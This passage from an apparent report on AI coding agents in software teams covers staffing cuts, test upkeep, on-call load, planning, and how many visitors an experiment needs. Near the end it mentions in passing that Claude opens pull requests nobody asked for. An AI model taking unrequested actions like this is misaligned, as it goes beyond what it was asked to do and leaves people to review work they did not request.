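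People's time is usually the larger cost. At Ramp, four engineers and a part-time product manager built the company's agent. Lopopolo's team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code that the agent had written, until the team turned its preferences into rules that agents now enforce in the background. Tests also need maintenance as they multiply. Almanak's full test suite took about 90 minutes at the start and 150 after 122 rounds, while the shorter set that runs every round takes 40. PostHog cut its main test run from about 23 minutes to 15, and has been working on a merge queue because changes that pass tests separately increasingly break the main branch when combined.

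Some companies recover the cost by employing fewer people. Chaaraoui writes in *A third of the team. Four times the PRs each. Higher quality* that Trackingplan went from eight engineers to three while the number of bugs halved. Eight engineers merged 52 pull requests in the first quarter of 2025, and four merged 91 in the third. That is about three and a half times as many per engineer, but only 75% more in total. Chaaraoui is a co-founder of the company, and the engineers who stayed may have been its most productive.

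A small team also has less room for absence. On a team of eight, each engineer might be on call one week in eight for code that an agent wrote, compared with one week in three on a team of three. DORA advises companies not to cut staff, partly because experienced people take their knowledge of the system with them when they leave. Even at Anthropic, Cherny said, new engineers get to know their colleagues less because they ask Claude their questions, so the company now encourages people to work in pairs.

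### Deciding what to build

If agents can build and check most things quickly, people's decisions about what to build may become the slowest step. Warner says this happened at NRC Health, where feedback from the new platform's stakeholders, rather than engineering, became the main bottleneck. On the Claude Code team, Fung's six-month plan was out of date by the third month. The team now plans shortly before it builds and replaces many design documents with prototypes that colleagues try.

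Prototypes can speed up decisions as well as development. The payment company could make two versions of the partial refund in an afternoon and show both to a few shops. This would probably settle how the screen should look faster than a meeting could, but it would not settle who pays the card fee.

DORA estimates that only about a third of the features companies release increase revenue. In its example, six extra features a year produce two successes, each worth 0.5% of a $100 million business, or about $1 million in total. Building 12 extra features instead of six would double that, but so would choosing features better, so that four of the six succeed. Choosing better would also leave the company with two failed features to maintain instead of eight.

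DORA argues that agents help here too, because easier prototyping lets a company try more ideas and keep only those that work. But the company still needs customers to try the ideas before it can tell which ones work, as it does with a canary. Suppose 5% of a shop's visitors buy something, and a new feature raises purchases by 0.5%, from 5% to 5.025%. Detecting that increase takes about 12 million visitors in each group, by the formula used for canaries. With 100,000 visitors a day, the test takes about eight months, however quickly an agent wrote the feature. Larger effects show up much sooner, so companies can reject bad ideas faster than they can confirm modestly good ones.

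The evidence that this is already the limit comes mainly from managers' accounts, and none of those cited here measures how long the decision takes. Almanak's logs show agents running out of work, but the cause was a dependency on another codebase, not a shortage of ideas. Ideas may not be scarce anyway. Cherny said Claude now finds possible features in users' posts and messages, and that he often wakes up to pull requests nobody asked for.

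At the 655 firms, about twice as many changes are in review as before, and they are waiting for reviewers. This suggests that deciding is not the slowest step at most companies, since slow decisions would leave reviewers short of changes to read.
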